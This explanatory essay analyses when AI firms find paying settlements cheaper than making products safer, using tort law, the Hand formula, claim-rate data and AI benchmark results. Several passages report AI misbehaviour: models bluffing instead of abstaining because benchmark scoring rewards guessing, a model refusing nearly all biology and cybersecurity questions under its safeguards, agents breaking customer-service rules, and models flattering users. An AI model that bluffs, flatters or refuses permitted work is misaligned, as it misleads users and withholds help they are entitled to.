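# Paying for AI harms instead of preventing them: when settlements cost a firm less than a safer product

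## What does it mean to pay for harms instead of preventing them?

Suppose people use an AI product a billion times a year and it seriously injures a hundred of them. The company that sells it can pay engineers to make the product safer, or leave the product alone and pay the people who bring claims. Most companies whose products can hurt people do some of each, and at some point they stop spending on safety and accept the claims that remain. Economists and lawyers who study accidents have long asked where a firm will stop, and whether the rest of society would want it to stop there.

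The harm rate is the share of uses in which an error injures someone in a way the law could compensate. A hundred injuries in a billion uses, for example, is a harm rate of one in ten million. The error rate is the share of uses in which the product gives a wrong or unsafe output, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For a chatbot, it can be far higher than the harm rate, since most wrong answers injure nobody. Neither rate is likely to reach zero. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) starts from the premise that AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect, so wider use inevitably brings some harm.

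### From injury to payment

An injury costs the firm nothing in court until someone brings a claim. The injured person has to suspect the product, find a lawyer who thinks the case is worth taking, and prove a case in tort, the branch of law that lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. According to Cooter and Ulen's textbook chapter *An Economic Theory of Tort Law*, a claimant traditionally has to prove three things: harm, a causal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and the breach of a duty the defendant owed.

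Each of these requirements rules out some cases. Someone who wasn't harmed can't sue, however dangerous the conduct. Cooter and Ulen imagine a fuel additive that wrecks turbocharged engines but not ordinary ones. The owner of an ordinary car may be outraged to learn of it but has no claim. Causation usually depends on whether the injury would have happened anyway, which is hard to establish when the injury is a suicide and the alleged cause is months of conversation with a chatbot.

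If the claim survives, the two sides usually bargain. Suppose both think the claimant has a 50% chance of winning $1 million, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. The claimant can expect to net $400,000 from a trial, and the firm can expect to lose $600,000. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off, which is why trials are rare and tend to happen when the two sides disagree about the odds. Many of these bargains are confidential settlements, which end a claim in exchange for payment and forbid disclosure of the terms or evidence.

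The claim rate is the share of harmed people who obtain any payment from the firm. The payout is what the firm spends on one paid claim, including its own legal costs. The firm's expected liability is the number of uses multiplied by the harm rate, the claim rate and the average payout. If twenty of the hundred injured people obtain payment, at an average payout of $1 million, expected liability is $20 million a year.

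### Negligence, strict liability and defect

What counts as a breach depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls negligence the dominant rule and strict liability the exception, mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. But according to Cooter and Ulen, American manufacturers are also strictly liable for harm from their defective products, although they note recent evidence of a drift away from this rule.

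Liability then depends heavily on what counts as "defective". Lawyers commonly separate manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design, from design defects, where the whole line is more dangerous than it should be. A firm is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. For design defects, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed, which makes the cost of being safer relevant again, so the rule works much like negligence. AI models fit this division poorly, since a flaw in a model reaches every user at once. Herbosch would count inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, and thinks tort law needs such refinements more than it needs replacing.

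All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. If it is a service, strict product liability does not apply and an injured user will generally have to prove negligence, for which the best evidence (what the firm tested, what it knew and which fixes it rejected) is in the firm's own files. American law has not settled the question, though courts have typically treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits over psychological harm against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In its filings there, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". Another National Law Review article points out that this label would be decisive if a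 court accepted it.

By contrast, the court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the chatbot app Character.AI, treated the app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has since settled. Some legislators do not want to wait for the courts. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would class chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in mid-November 2026.

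*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes firms liable for harm caused by defective products, including software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must still prove defect, damage and causation. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it, and the firm may then rebut that presumption. Firms cannot exclude this liability by contract.

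The new rules cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, but member states must first write them into national law. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), three of the twenty-seven had done so with less than four months left, and twelve more had draft laws.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to state how much care is reasonable comes from a court case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, two men from the tug *Carroll* adjusted the lines of a group of moored barges in New York harbour. The lines failed and the barges drifted. A tanker's propeller made a hole in one of them, the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left at five o'clock the previous afternoon.

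In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against such accidents depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He observed that P and L rise in a storm or a crowded harbour. He allowed that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", but held that in those busy waters the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had some excuse. The owner of the sunken barge was therefore careless and had to absorb a third of the loss from the sinking. Judges do not decide every negligence case this way. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care*, a handout for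 a torts course, presents the formula as one of several arguments that courts use.

To apply the formula properly, one has to compare the cost of a particular precaution with the reduction in expected loss that it brings. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, has a small example, in which an accident causes a loss of 100:

| Level of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total cost to society |
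|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and saves 5, so it is worth doing. Going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and saves only 2, so it is not. But if a court tested high care as a single package, it would see a cost of 6 and a drop in expected loss from 15 to 8, a saving of 7. The package would pass, and the court would require a second step that costs more than it saves. The same mistake can also excuse a firm that does nothing. If high care cost 9 instead of 6, the package would fail, and the firm could cite that failure while ignoring the first step, which would have passed on its own. A court therefore has to apply the formula to each further precaution in turn, rather than ask whether the product is safe enough.

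Cooter and Ulen give the general version. Let x be the amount of precaution, w its price per unit, p(x) the probability of an accident and A the harm if one happens. The total cost to society is wx + p(x)A. It is lowest where w = −p′(x)A, which means the last unit of precaution costs as much as the expected harm it prevents.

At the best level of care in Shavell's table, accidents still happen one time in ten. Some accidents usually remain because the cheap and effective precautions come first, and each further one tends to prevent less harm for the money. Preventing the last few injuries may require withdrawing the product from everyone who uses it safely. However, a single inexpensive fix may eliminate a hazard, and some products do more harm than good at any level of care and should not be sold.

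The conclusion is sound only if L is valued correctly. Cooter and Ulen concede that no sum of money would make parents indifferent to losing their child. If courts set L too low, too many injuries will look acceptable. Shavell also leaves fairness and the distribution of losses out of the main analysis for convenience. That omission matters here because the hundred people who get hurt are mostly not the people who gain from a cheaper product, and total costs don't show who loses and who gains.

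In principle, either liability rule can lead a firm to take the best level of care. Under strict liability with full payment, the firm bears the costs in the last column of the table, so it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, with moderate care as the legal standard, it can spend 3 and owe nothing, or take no care and expect to owe 15. It again chooses moderate care, but the victims now bear the remaining loss of 10. This difference matters for anything people use a billion times. As Shavell explained in a 2005 survey, a careful firm does not pay for the remaining accidents under negligence, so it has no reason to limit the number of uses, and the activity grows too large.

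### Two refusals that look alike

Cooter and Ulen describe a maker of fuel additives that calculates strict quality control would cost more than the engines it would save. The firm lets quality slip, and the owner of a ruined car sues. Ford's memo on the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, became notorious for a similar comparison. Whether a firm that reasons this way is doing wrong in the economic sense depends on what it has counted as harm.

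Suppose each of the hundred injuries in the earlier example causes a $1 million loss, and under strict liability twenty people obtain $1 million each. If engineers could halve the number of injuries for $70 million a year, the fix would cost more than the $50 million of harm it prevents. A firm that declines the fix makes an efficient refusal, because a planner counting everyone's losses would make the same choice.

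If the fix cost $30 million and nothing else changed, it would still prevent $50 million of harm, leaving society $20 million better off each year. But halving the injuries would also halve the paid claims, from twenty to ten, so the firm would save only $10 million and would decline this fix too. A negligence rule would not change the result, even though the refusal plainly fails Hand's test. The firm could escape all liability by making the fix, but that would save it at most $20 million, which is still less than the $30 million cost.

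Outsiders can't infer a firm's motive from its settlements alone, because both kinds of refusal involve a known hazard, a fix that the firm has turned down, and a stream of settlements. To distinguish the two, they would need to know the cost of the fix, the number of injuries it would prevent, and the share of the total loss that the firm pays, and they seldom know all three.

The inefficient refusal arises because the firm bears only part of the harm. In a second chapter, *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, Cooter and Ulen list the simple theory's assumptions: decision makers are rational, there is no safety regulation or insurance, injurers can and do pay in full, and litigation is free. Real cases depart from most of these assumptions, and the resulting errors need not all favour the firm. If payouts plus legal costs exceed the victims' losses, a firm may spend too much on safety.

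The $30 million case is an equilibrium because no party gains by changing course alone. The firm would be $20 million a year worse off if it made the fix. An injured person loses by suing if the claim would cost more to pursue than it is likely to bring in, and one with a decent settlement offer expects to lose by insisting on a trial. Calling this an equilibrium doesn't imply approval, though in Shavell's models, where injurers pay in full and courts set the standard of care correctly, the equilibrium can be the best outcome available. It also doesn't imply that the arrangement will last. The firm would do better to fix the product if the claim rate in this example more than tripled or the price of the fix fell below $10 million.

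## At what harm rate is paying cheaper than fixing?

A safety fix saves a firm money by sparing it claims. Let N be the number of uses a year, q the claim rate and s the average payout. Lowering the harm rate by d then prevents N × d injuries a year and saves the firm N × d × q × s. A fix that costs F a year pays for itself when

F < N × d × q × s.

In this illustration, people again use a chatbot a billion times a year, and it injures a hundred of them. This time only one victim in ten is paid, at an average cost to the firm of $2 million, though each victim actually loses $5 million. The firm pays $20 million a year, and the victims lose $500 million.

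Suppose engineers can halve the harm rate. That would prevent fifty injuries, only five of which would have led to a payment, so the firm would save $10 million and society $250 million. If the work costs $50 million a year, the firm won't do it, even though society would gain a net $200 million. A negligence rule wouldn't change the firm's decision, because even if doing the work freed it from all liability, it would save only $20 million.

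It is often easier to think in terms of the cost per injury prevented. The firm will spend up to q × s, or $200,000, to prevent one injury, while society should be willing to spend up to $5 million. The fix in the example costs $1 million per injury prevented, so it is worth it for society but not for the firm. The firm bears four cents of every dollar of harm. For it to bear the whole dollar at this claim rate, the average payout would have to be $50 million. Proposals to multiply damages are based on this reasoning.

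The break-even harm rate is the rate at which a fix costs the firm exactly what it saves in payouts. For a fix that costs F and removes a share r of all injuries, that rate is F ÷ (N × r × q × s). For the $50 million fix that halves injuries, it is 5 in 10 million, or 500 injuries a year. Below that rate, paying is cheaper for the firm. The break-even rate for society is 0.2 in 10 million, or 20 injuries a year. Between 20 and 500 injuries a year, the firm therefore saves money by not making a fix that is worth its cost to society.

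The firm's figure moves a good deal with the claim rate and the payout:

| Claim rate | Average payout | Break-even harm rate | Injuries a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | 5 in 10 million | 500 |
| 10% | $5 million | 2 in 10 million | 200 |
| 50% | $2 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 50% | $5 million | 0.4 in 10 million | 40 |
| 100% | $5 million | 0.2 in 10 million | 20 |

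In the last row every victim recovers the full loss, and the firm's break-even coincides with society's.

### Does a large number of users favour paying?

A settlement that would worry a small firm may be minor relative to the revenue of a firm with billions of users. But wider use brings more injuries as well as more revenue, and how scale affects the choice between paying and fixing depends on how the cost of the fix grows with use.

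Some fixes, such as retraining a model on better data or redesigning a dangerous feature, cost about the same however many people use the product. Suppose the $50 million fix is of this kind and the chatbot grows to ten billion uses a year at the same harm rate. It would then cause a thousand injuries a year, and the firm would pay out $200 million. Halving the harm rate would save $100 million, so the firm would buy the fix, as it would at any volume above five billion uses. A small rival with a hundred million uses would save only $1 million a year from the same work. High volume therefore favours fixing when the fix has a fixed cost, contrary to the common belief.

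Other fixes cost something every time. The firm might run a second model to check each answer, let the model reason for longer, or have a person review the output. If the cost is c per use, N appears on both sides of the rule and cancels:

c < d × q × s.

In the example, the right-hand side is one cent, so a check that costs five cents per use loses the firm four cents per use at any scale. Over a billion uses, the firm would spend $50 million to save $10 million. Society gains 25 cents per use from the same check, so the firm turns down a fix worth five times its cost.

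Most real fixes combine a fixed cost, A, with a per-unit cost, c. The firm buys the fix when A/N + c is less than one cent. As N grows, A/N approaches zero, but c stays the same.

Human review is probably the most familiar per-use cost. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes the wide adoption of imperfect coding assistants partly to the people who approve the output before it takes effect. Nobody approves a customer-service chatbot's replies before they reach the user. The reviewer of AI-written code usually works for the AI firm's customer, so the customer pays for the review rather than the AI firm.

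Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that driverless cars also depend on people, who work out of sight in teleoperation centres. He was mainly thinking of Waymo, but acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge of the company. Economics Online's *The Economics of AI Hallucinations and Error Costs*, a short essay with little data, predicts that firms will keep human checkers in fields such as pharmaceuticals and law, where one error can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and drop them in fast food. The rule above gives the same prediction, because checking each use saves money only if it costs less than the expected payouts per use.

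A firm can also check only the riskiest uses. Suppose it could identify the riskiest 1%, and these accounted for 80% of the injuries that the five-cent check prevents. Checking only those would cost an average of 0.05 cents per use and save 0.8 cents, so the firm would come out ahead. A good way of sorting uses by risk may therefore do more for safety than a better check.

An AI system could help with this sorting if it were more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues measured this in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Recent models' confidence has generally become better at separating successes from failures on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. It has not on GAIA, which tests general assistant work such as web research, and some of the newest models separate them less well than their predecessors did. However, a firm can also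 sort by the subject of a conversation, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence. For example, a chatbot company can reasonably treat a user who mentions suicide differently from one who wants a recipe.

### Why the last errors cost the most

Karpathy described Tesla's work as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, one that works 99% of the time has its second, and in his experience each further nine takes the same amount of work. If so, equal spending removes a tenth as many errors each time. This is an engineer's rule of thumb (he was unsure whether his team got through two nines or three in five years) and it concerns errors rather than injuries. Still, it is easy to see what it would imply for the chatbot if each nine cost $50 million a year:

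| Harm rate falls from | to | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury prevented | Firm saves | Society saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 900 | $56,000 | $180 million | $4.5 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 90 | $560,000 | $18 million | $450 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | 9 | $5.6 million | $1.8 million | $45 million |

The firm would pay for the step in the first row and stop at one injury in ten million uses. Society would want one more step, to one injury in 100 million uses, but not the step in the last row, which would cost $50 million and save $45 million. Some injuries would remain in both cases.

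Economists usually assume rising costs in their models. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, study whether the developer or the user of an AI system should be liable for its errors. They assume that each further gain in accuracy costs the developer more than the last, that a given gain costs more the better the technology already is, and that perfect accuracy is infinitely expensive. The paper makes these assumptions because they seem reasonable, and the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

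*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model that has seen a person's birthday once or never cannot work it out from other birthdays. The paper shows that after initial training on a large body of text, a model should produce falsehoods about such facts at a rate at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. Rare facts are numerous and few users ask about any given one, so a firm that corrects a mistake about an obscure drug interaction may help only a handful of people, far fewer than if it corrected one about a common medicine.

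Tests of current systems also suggest that reliability is harder to improve than ability. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task in τ-bench and GAIA. Accuracy rose much faster over that period than reliability, by which they mean consistent behaviour, tolerance of small changes in the task, and well-judged confidence. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. But the newest models broke the rules of τ-bench's customer-service tasks much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The drop in violations would matter more to a liability lawyer than the slow gains in reliability, because an agent doesn't injure anyone by taking a different route to the right answer each time.

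*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in sets of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but got all four variants right in an average of only 85.8% of sets. Compounding explains most of that drop, since four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. A firm that buys longer reasoning pays for it on every use but may get better answers on relatively few.

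The cost of a given nine of reliability can fall over time. Models improve quickly, and a fix that costs $50 million this year may cost $5 million in two years. At that price, the firm in the example would halve its harm rate without any pressure from courts. While the firm waits, however, fifty people a year suffer harm that the fix would have prevented, and at a claim rate of 10% they bear most of the losses themselves.

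Firms also have trouble measuring the relevant harm rates. To be 95% confident that fewer than one use in ten million injures someone, a firm would need about thirty million test uses without an injury. The τ-bench test used by Rabanser and colleagues has 26 tasks. A firm will therefore learn its harm rate mostly after release, from complaints and claims, and may have only a rough idea of d when it decides whether to fix the product.

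### Refusing to answer

Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would make no errors if it always answered "I don't know." It would also be useless, so the practical question is how sure a model should be before it answers.

Suppose a right answer is worth ten cents, declining is worth nothing, and one wrong answer in a million injures someone. With the earlier claim rate and payout, each wrong answer costs the firm 20 cents on average. If the chance of being right is p, answering is profitable when 10p exceeds 20(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds. Each wrong answer costs victims $5 on average, and if we count that loss instead of the firm's, the model should answer only when p is above 98%. A firm that pays for a small part of the harm will therefore want a model that answers many questions it should decline.

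The usual way of grading models pushes further in the same direction. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models still bluff after the later stages of training. They would rather change the scoring of the main benchmarks than add more specialised tests of hallucination. Liability differs from such benchmarks in at least one respect, because wrong answers can cost a firm money.

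Developers can adjust how often a model gives false answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that rewards models for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. Changing the size of the reward moved the models along the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. A moderate reward cut false answers considerably with little loss of performance, especially in larger models.

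In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave sound answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama gave false answers to 30% and declined the rest, while Gemma almost never declined and gave false answers to 58.7%. Gemma therefore made nearly twice as many errors as Llama with the same knowledge. But three other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of the questions or more, which few customers would tolerate for long.

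*FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, measured the effect of declining to answer more directly by putting 1,800 questions to five models with and without an "I don't know" option. The option raised every model's accuracy on the questions it answered but lowered its overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those answers, so a model that answers 60% of questions and gets 90% of them right scores 54%. One of the five, GPT-6-Astra, chose the option so often that it answered few questions.

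The most accurate model is not necessarily the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, so a model's overall error rate also depends on its accuracy. For example, a model with 68% accuracy and a 25% hallucination rate is wrong on 8% of all questions.

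Agents face the same choice when they decide whether to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models and found that those better at acting correctly tended to be worse at holding back when they should. All but one leaned towards acting. The correlation between the two abilities was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, so a developer evidently has room to improve both at once.

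Models also tend to decline the wrong questions. *HalluHard* (2026) compared questions about obscure facts with questions about invented ones. Models declined more often when the subject was invented and guessed more often when it was obscure, perhaps because their training data often contained some trace of the obscure facts but none of the invented ones. This is a problem for a firm that hopes to avoid legal claims by having its model decline when it can't answer reliably, because users may act on an answer about a real but obscure medicine, which is harder to check than most. Declining can also do harm, for example when someone has just swallowed poison and needs to know what to do.

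### Costs outside the formula

Stricter safeguards drive away some harmless use. If a fix eliminates a share u of uses, each earning a profit of m, the firm loses u × m per original use on top of the engineering cost. Losing 8% of uses that each earn five cents would cost 0.4 cents per original use, compared with the one cent the fix in the example saves. If each use earned twenty cents, the loss would be 1.6 cents, and the firm would refuse the fix even if the engineering were free. The lost uses also reduce the fix's benefit to society, since people who can no longer use the product lose what it did for them.

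Anthropic's recent models give some idea of this cost. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in one composite index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because of its safeguards. Another tester, Vals AI, saw it refuse nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity. A user whose question goes to an older model still gets an answer, so the 8% figure overstates the lost value. A later issue, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, reports that Anthropic dropped this fallback for biology, chemistry and life-science questions in Claude Opus 5, which the company considers less dangerous in those areas. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop deliberate misuse, but a firm trying to prevent accidental injuries would face the same kind of loss.

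Other omitted costs make paying less attractive. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, model a firm's expected profit from a technology as its commercial value minus the probability of injury times the firm's expected cost per injury. They expect that cost to be positive even for a fully insured firm, because lawsuits take up employees' time and damage the firm's reputation.

Their most striking example is DuPont, which supplied a raw material for jaw implants made by a company called Vitek. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 because of the many lawsuits against it, and patients then sued DuPont. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million, while its revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. Its claim rate was zero, so the formula would put its liability at zero. A firm that expects to fight claims should add what it will spend on the ones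 it wins.

Let v be all such costs per injury, including the profit lost when customers leave after bad publicity. The firm will now spend up to q × s + v to prevent an injury. The $50 million fix costs $1 million per injury prevented, so v would have to exceed $800,000 before the firm would pay for it, or $40 million a year across the fifty injuries. A single notorious death could plausibly cost a large AI company that much in lost subscriptions, while forty-nine injuries that nobody reads about might cost it nothing. So v depends heavily on publicity, and a firm can reduce it by keeping injuries quiet as well as by preventing them.

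The formula also uses averages, and nobody knows the averages for a new kind of product. Suppose the firm thinks there is an 80% chance that claims continue as in the example and a 20% chance that a landmark verdict raises the claim rate to 50% and the payout to $4 million. The average claim rate is then 18% and the average payout is $2.4 million, so multiplying them gives $432,000 per injury. The correct expectation is $560,000, because the high claim rate and the high payout occur together. Multiplying the separate averages therefore underestimates the firm's liability, although in this case even $560,000 isn't enough to justify the fix.

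Correlation between claims also matters. If injuries are independent, the firm can expect ten paid claims a year and will usually see between four and sixteen, for a bill of $8 million to $32 million that it can budget for. If instead a single flaw produces a hundred paid claims in one year out of ten, and the other nine years have none, the average is the same, but a small firm might not survive the $200 million bill. General Motors survived paying about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over a faulty ignition switch linked to 124 deaths, according to Galasso and Luo. An owner who worries about bad years will pay more than the formula suggests to avoid them, unless bankruptcy would leave others with most of the bill.

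### When one repair removes many errors

A model's errors are often strongly correlated, because one flaw reaches every user and can cause many injuries. Suppose that sixty of the hundred injuries come from wrong dosage advice about one common drug, and that correcting the advice costs $5 million a year. That is about $83,000 per injury prevented, well under the firm's limit of $200,000, so the firm corrects it. The remaining forty injuries have scattered causes, and halving them would cost another $50 million, or $2.5 million per injury prevented. The firm will refuse to spend that much, even though society should still accept the expense.

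If the managers in this example had considered only the $50 million programme to halve all injuries, they would have rejected it and might never have noticed the $5 million repair that achieves more. A court makes the same mistake when it applies the Hand formula to a whole package of precautions instead of to each one. The cost of preventing each further error rises once a firm has found its cheap repairs, but a firm that hasn't looked for them can't assume it has reached that point.

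Karpathy spoke of "pockets of behavior that need patching" once a product meets the real world, and there is some evidence that developers do patch them. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study that followed known weaknesses of language models over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invent references. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability improved more in the areas developers seem to have worked on deliberately than in others.

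But a systematic error isn't always cheap to remove. Three of the weaknesses in the Stanford study had become worse, including the tendency to flatter users. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench for every model Rabanser and colleagues tested. The weakness in visual perception that Kelly and colleagues found is also systematic, and removing it may take a better model rather than a patch. A better model would be a large fixed cost, which a firm with ten billion uses can justify much more easily than one with a hundred million.

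A firm also has to discover a shared flaw before it can repair it. With a claim rate of 10%, a firm that looks only at paid claims will learn of the first injury after ten have occurred, on average, and probably won't recognise a pattern until many more have. It can find the flaw sooner by also investigating complaints that never become claims. In the dosage example, making the repair after ten injuries instead of sixty would save the firm $10 million in payouts and the victims $250 million.

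## How many harmed people are paid, and how much?

The chatbot example assumes a claim rate of 10%. Nobody appears to have measured the real rate for an AI product, partly because that would require counting harmed people who never complained. Researchers have measured claim rates for more familiar injuries, and the rate for all injuries combined seems to be below 10%.

### Where claims drop out

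A victim first has to realise that an AI system was involved. Someone whose insurer stops paying for treatment may see only the letter saying so. In a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how much care elderly patients will need, the plaintiffs allege that staff withheld the tool's reports from patients who asked for them, saying the reports were proprietary. The insurer denies this. Even people who know that an AI was involved may blame the injury on bad luck, or on themselves for trusting the answer.

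It is hard to prove that an AI system caused a harm. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI system that acts as a doctor. If a patient gets worse, the advice may have been bad, the patient may have ignored it, or the disease may have progressed. When the medical record lets a court tell these apart, making the AI firm pay for its own errors can produce the right amount of care. When the record isn't detailed enough, that may be impossible. The firm also helps design the record, so it can reduce its liability by changing what the system logs rather than what it advises.

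Many losses are also too small for a lawyer to take the case. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, often a third. If a client recovers all of a $30,000 loss, a third is $10,000, which might not cover one expert witness. Shepherd (2014) argues that many victims of medical malpractice never claim because no lawyer will take their case. A firm whose product does a little harm to each of many people therefore faces little risk from individual lawsuits, however large the total harm.

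The claim rate can be very low even if only about half of the remaining victims drop out at each step. Suppose half the victims suspect the product, half of those look for a lawyer, 40% of those find one, and half of those get some money. The claim rate is then 5%.

### What the terms of service can exclude

Many users have also agreed to limits on what they can claim. OpenAI's terms for American consumers that took effect in December 2024 cap its liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. They also require individual arbitration and bar class actions, though new users have thirty days to opt out of arbitration. Under these terms, a subscriber paying $20 a month who lost $3,000 by following bad tax advice would have to arbitrate alone for at most $240, which few people would bother to do.

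Such terms protect a firm much less when somebody is physically hurt. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses and class-action waivers if the user had fair notice of them. They are more reluctant to enforce a cap on damages for bodily injury, and many refuse if the firm was grossly negligent. The seller of a defective product usually can't disclaim liability for injuring people, so a chatbot firm's terms may protect it less if the chatbot counts as a product rather than a service. In the EU, firms cannot contract out of product liability.

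An injured third party, such as a pedestrian or someone whom a user attacks, never accepted the terms, so neither the cap nor the arbitration clause applies. But third parties have to show that the firm owed them a duty of care, and they have probably never seen the conversation that led to the injury. American states differ on whether a dead user's arbitration agreement binds relatives who sue for their own losses.

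### Measured claim rates

The classic survey of accident victims is *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It estimated that accidental injuries cost about 4% of national output a year and found that injured people and their households bore a substantial share of that cost. Only 19% of the injured considered a liability claim. Victims of motor accidents used the courts and liability insurance more than other victims did, and they were more likely to have serious injuries and to blame somebody else.

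The *RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* (Hensler, 2012) asked people about injuries from the past year. It left out deaths, injuries that put the victim in an institution, and harm from pharmaceutical products, which are some of the cases in which a claim is most likely to be worth the trouble. But considering a claim does not mean receiving money. David Engel, a law professor who wrote a book on why Americans seldom sue, says that more than 90% of injured people make no claim against the injurer or its insurer, and that about 4% hire a lawyer (University at Buffalo, 2017).

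These figures can't be used directly in the formula for expected liability because they cover all injuries, including those for which nobody else was responsible, such as most falls in a person's own bath. The formula requires the share of victims who are paid among those the law could compensate. Calculating that share requires identifying those victims independently of who sued.

The Harvard Medical Practice Study took a random sample of 31,429 people hospitalized in New York State in 1984, and doctors reviewed their medical records for injuries caused by negligent treatment. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, then matched the records with statewide data on malpractice claims. Eight of the 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed a claim, which is 1.53% after weighting the sample to represent the state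 (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%). The claim rate as defined here must be lower, since some claims fail.

In the same study, the researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries statewide and counted 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries per claim. The share of victims who claimed was well below the 13% this ratio suggests, because most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers had not judged negligent. Nearly all the negligent injuries therefore led to no claim, while many claims involved doctors who may have done nothing wrong. Claims of this kind also weaken deterrence under a negligence rule, because a careful hospital gains less from its care if patients sue it anyway.

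In *An "Epidemic" of Medical Malpractice*, The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer with an obvious interest in the question, criticises the study. It points out that two reviewing doctors only had to think, on average, that negligence was more likely than not, and that 56% of the injuries from treatment were minor and healed within a month. The second objection seems to me more important for anyone using these numbers, since few people sue over an injury that has already healed.

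Low claim rates matter less to a firm's incentives if the worst injuries produce most of the claims. Suppose ninety victims lose $10,000 each and ten lose $5 million each. If five of the ten recover in full and nobody else recovers anything, the claim rate is only 5%, but the firm pays $25 million of the $50.9 million in losses, or 49%. Multiplying the number of victims by the claim rate and the average loss would put its bill at about $2.5 million. The formula should therefore use the average payout on claims that people bring, and it works best when applied separately to minor and serious injuries.

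Injuries from chatbots probably resemble medical injuries more than car crashes. A driver knows that a crash has happened and usually who else was in it, while a patient who follows bad advice may already have been ill, and the other side holds the records containing the evidence.

The law can also change the share of injured people who claim. Britain cut compensation for whiplash in 2021, and APIL's *The Justice Gap* reports that road injury victims have since become far less likely to claim. APIL represents claimants' lawyers, who lost business through the change, but one would expect fewer people to claim when claims are worth less.

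### What a death costs

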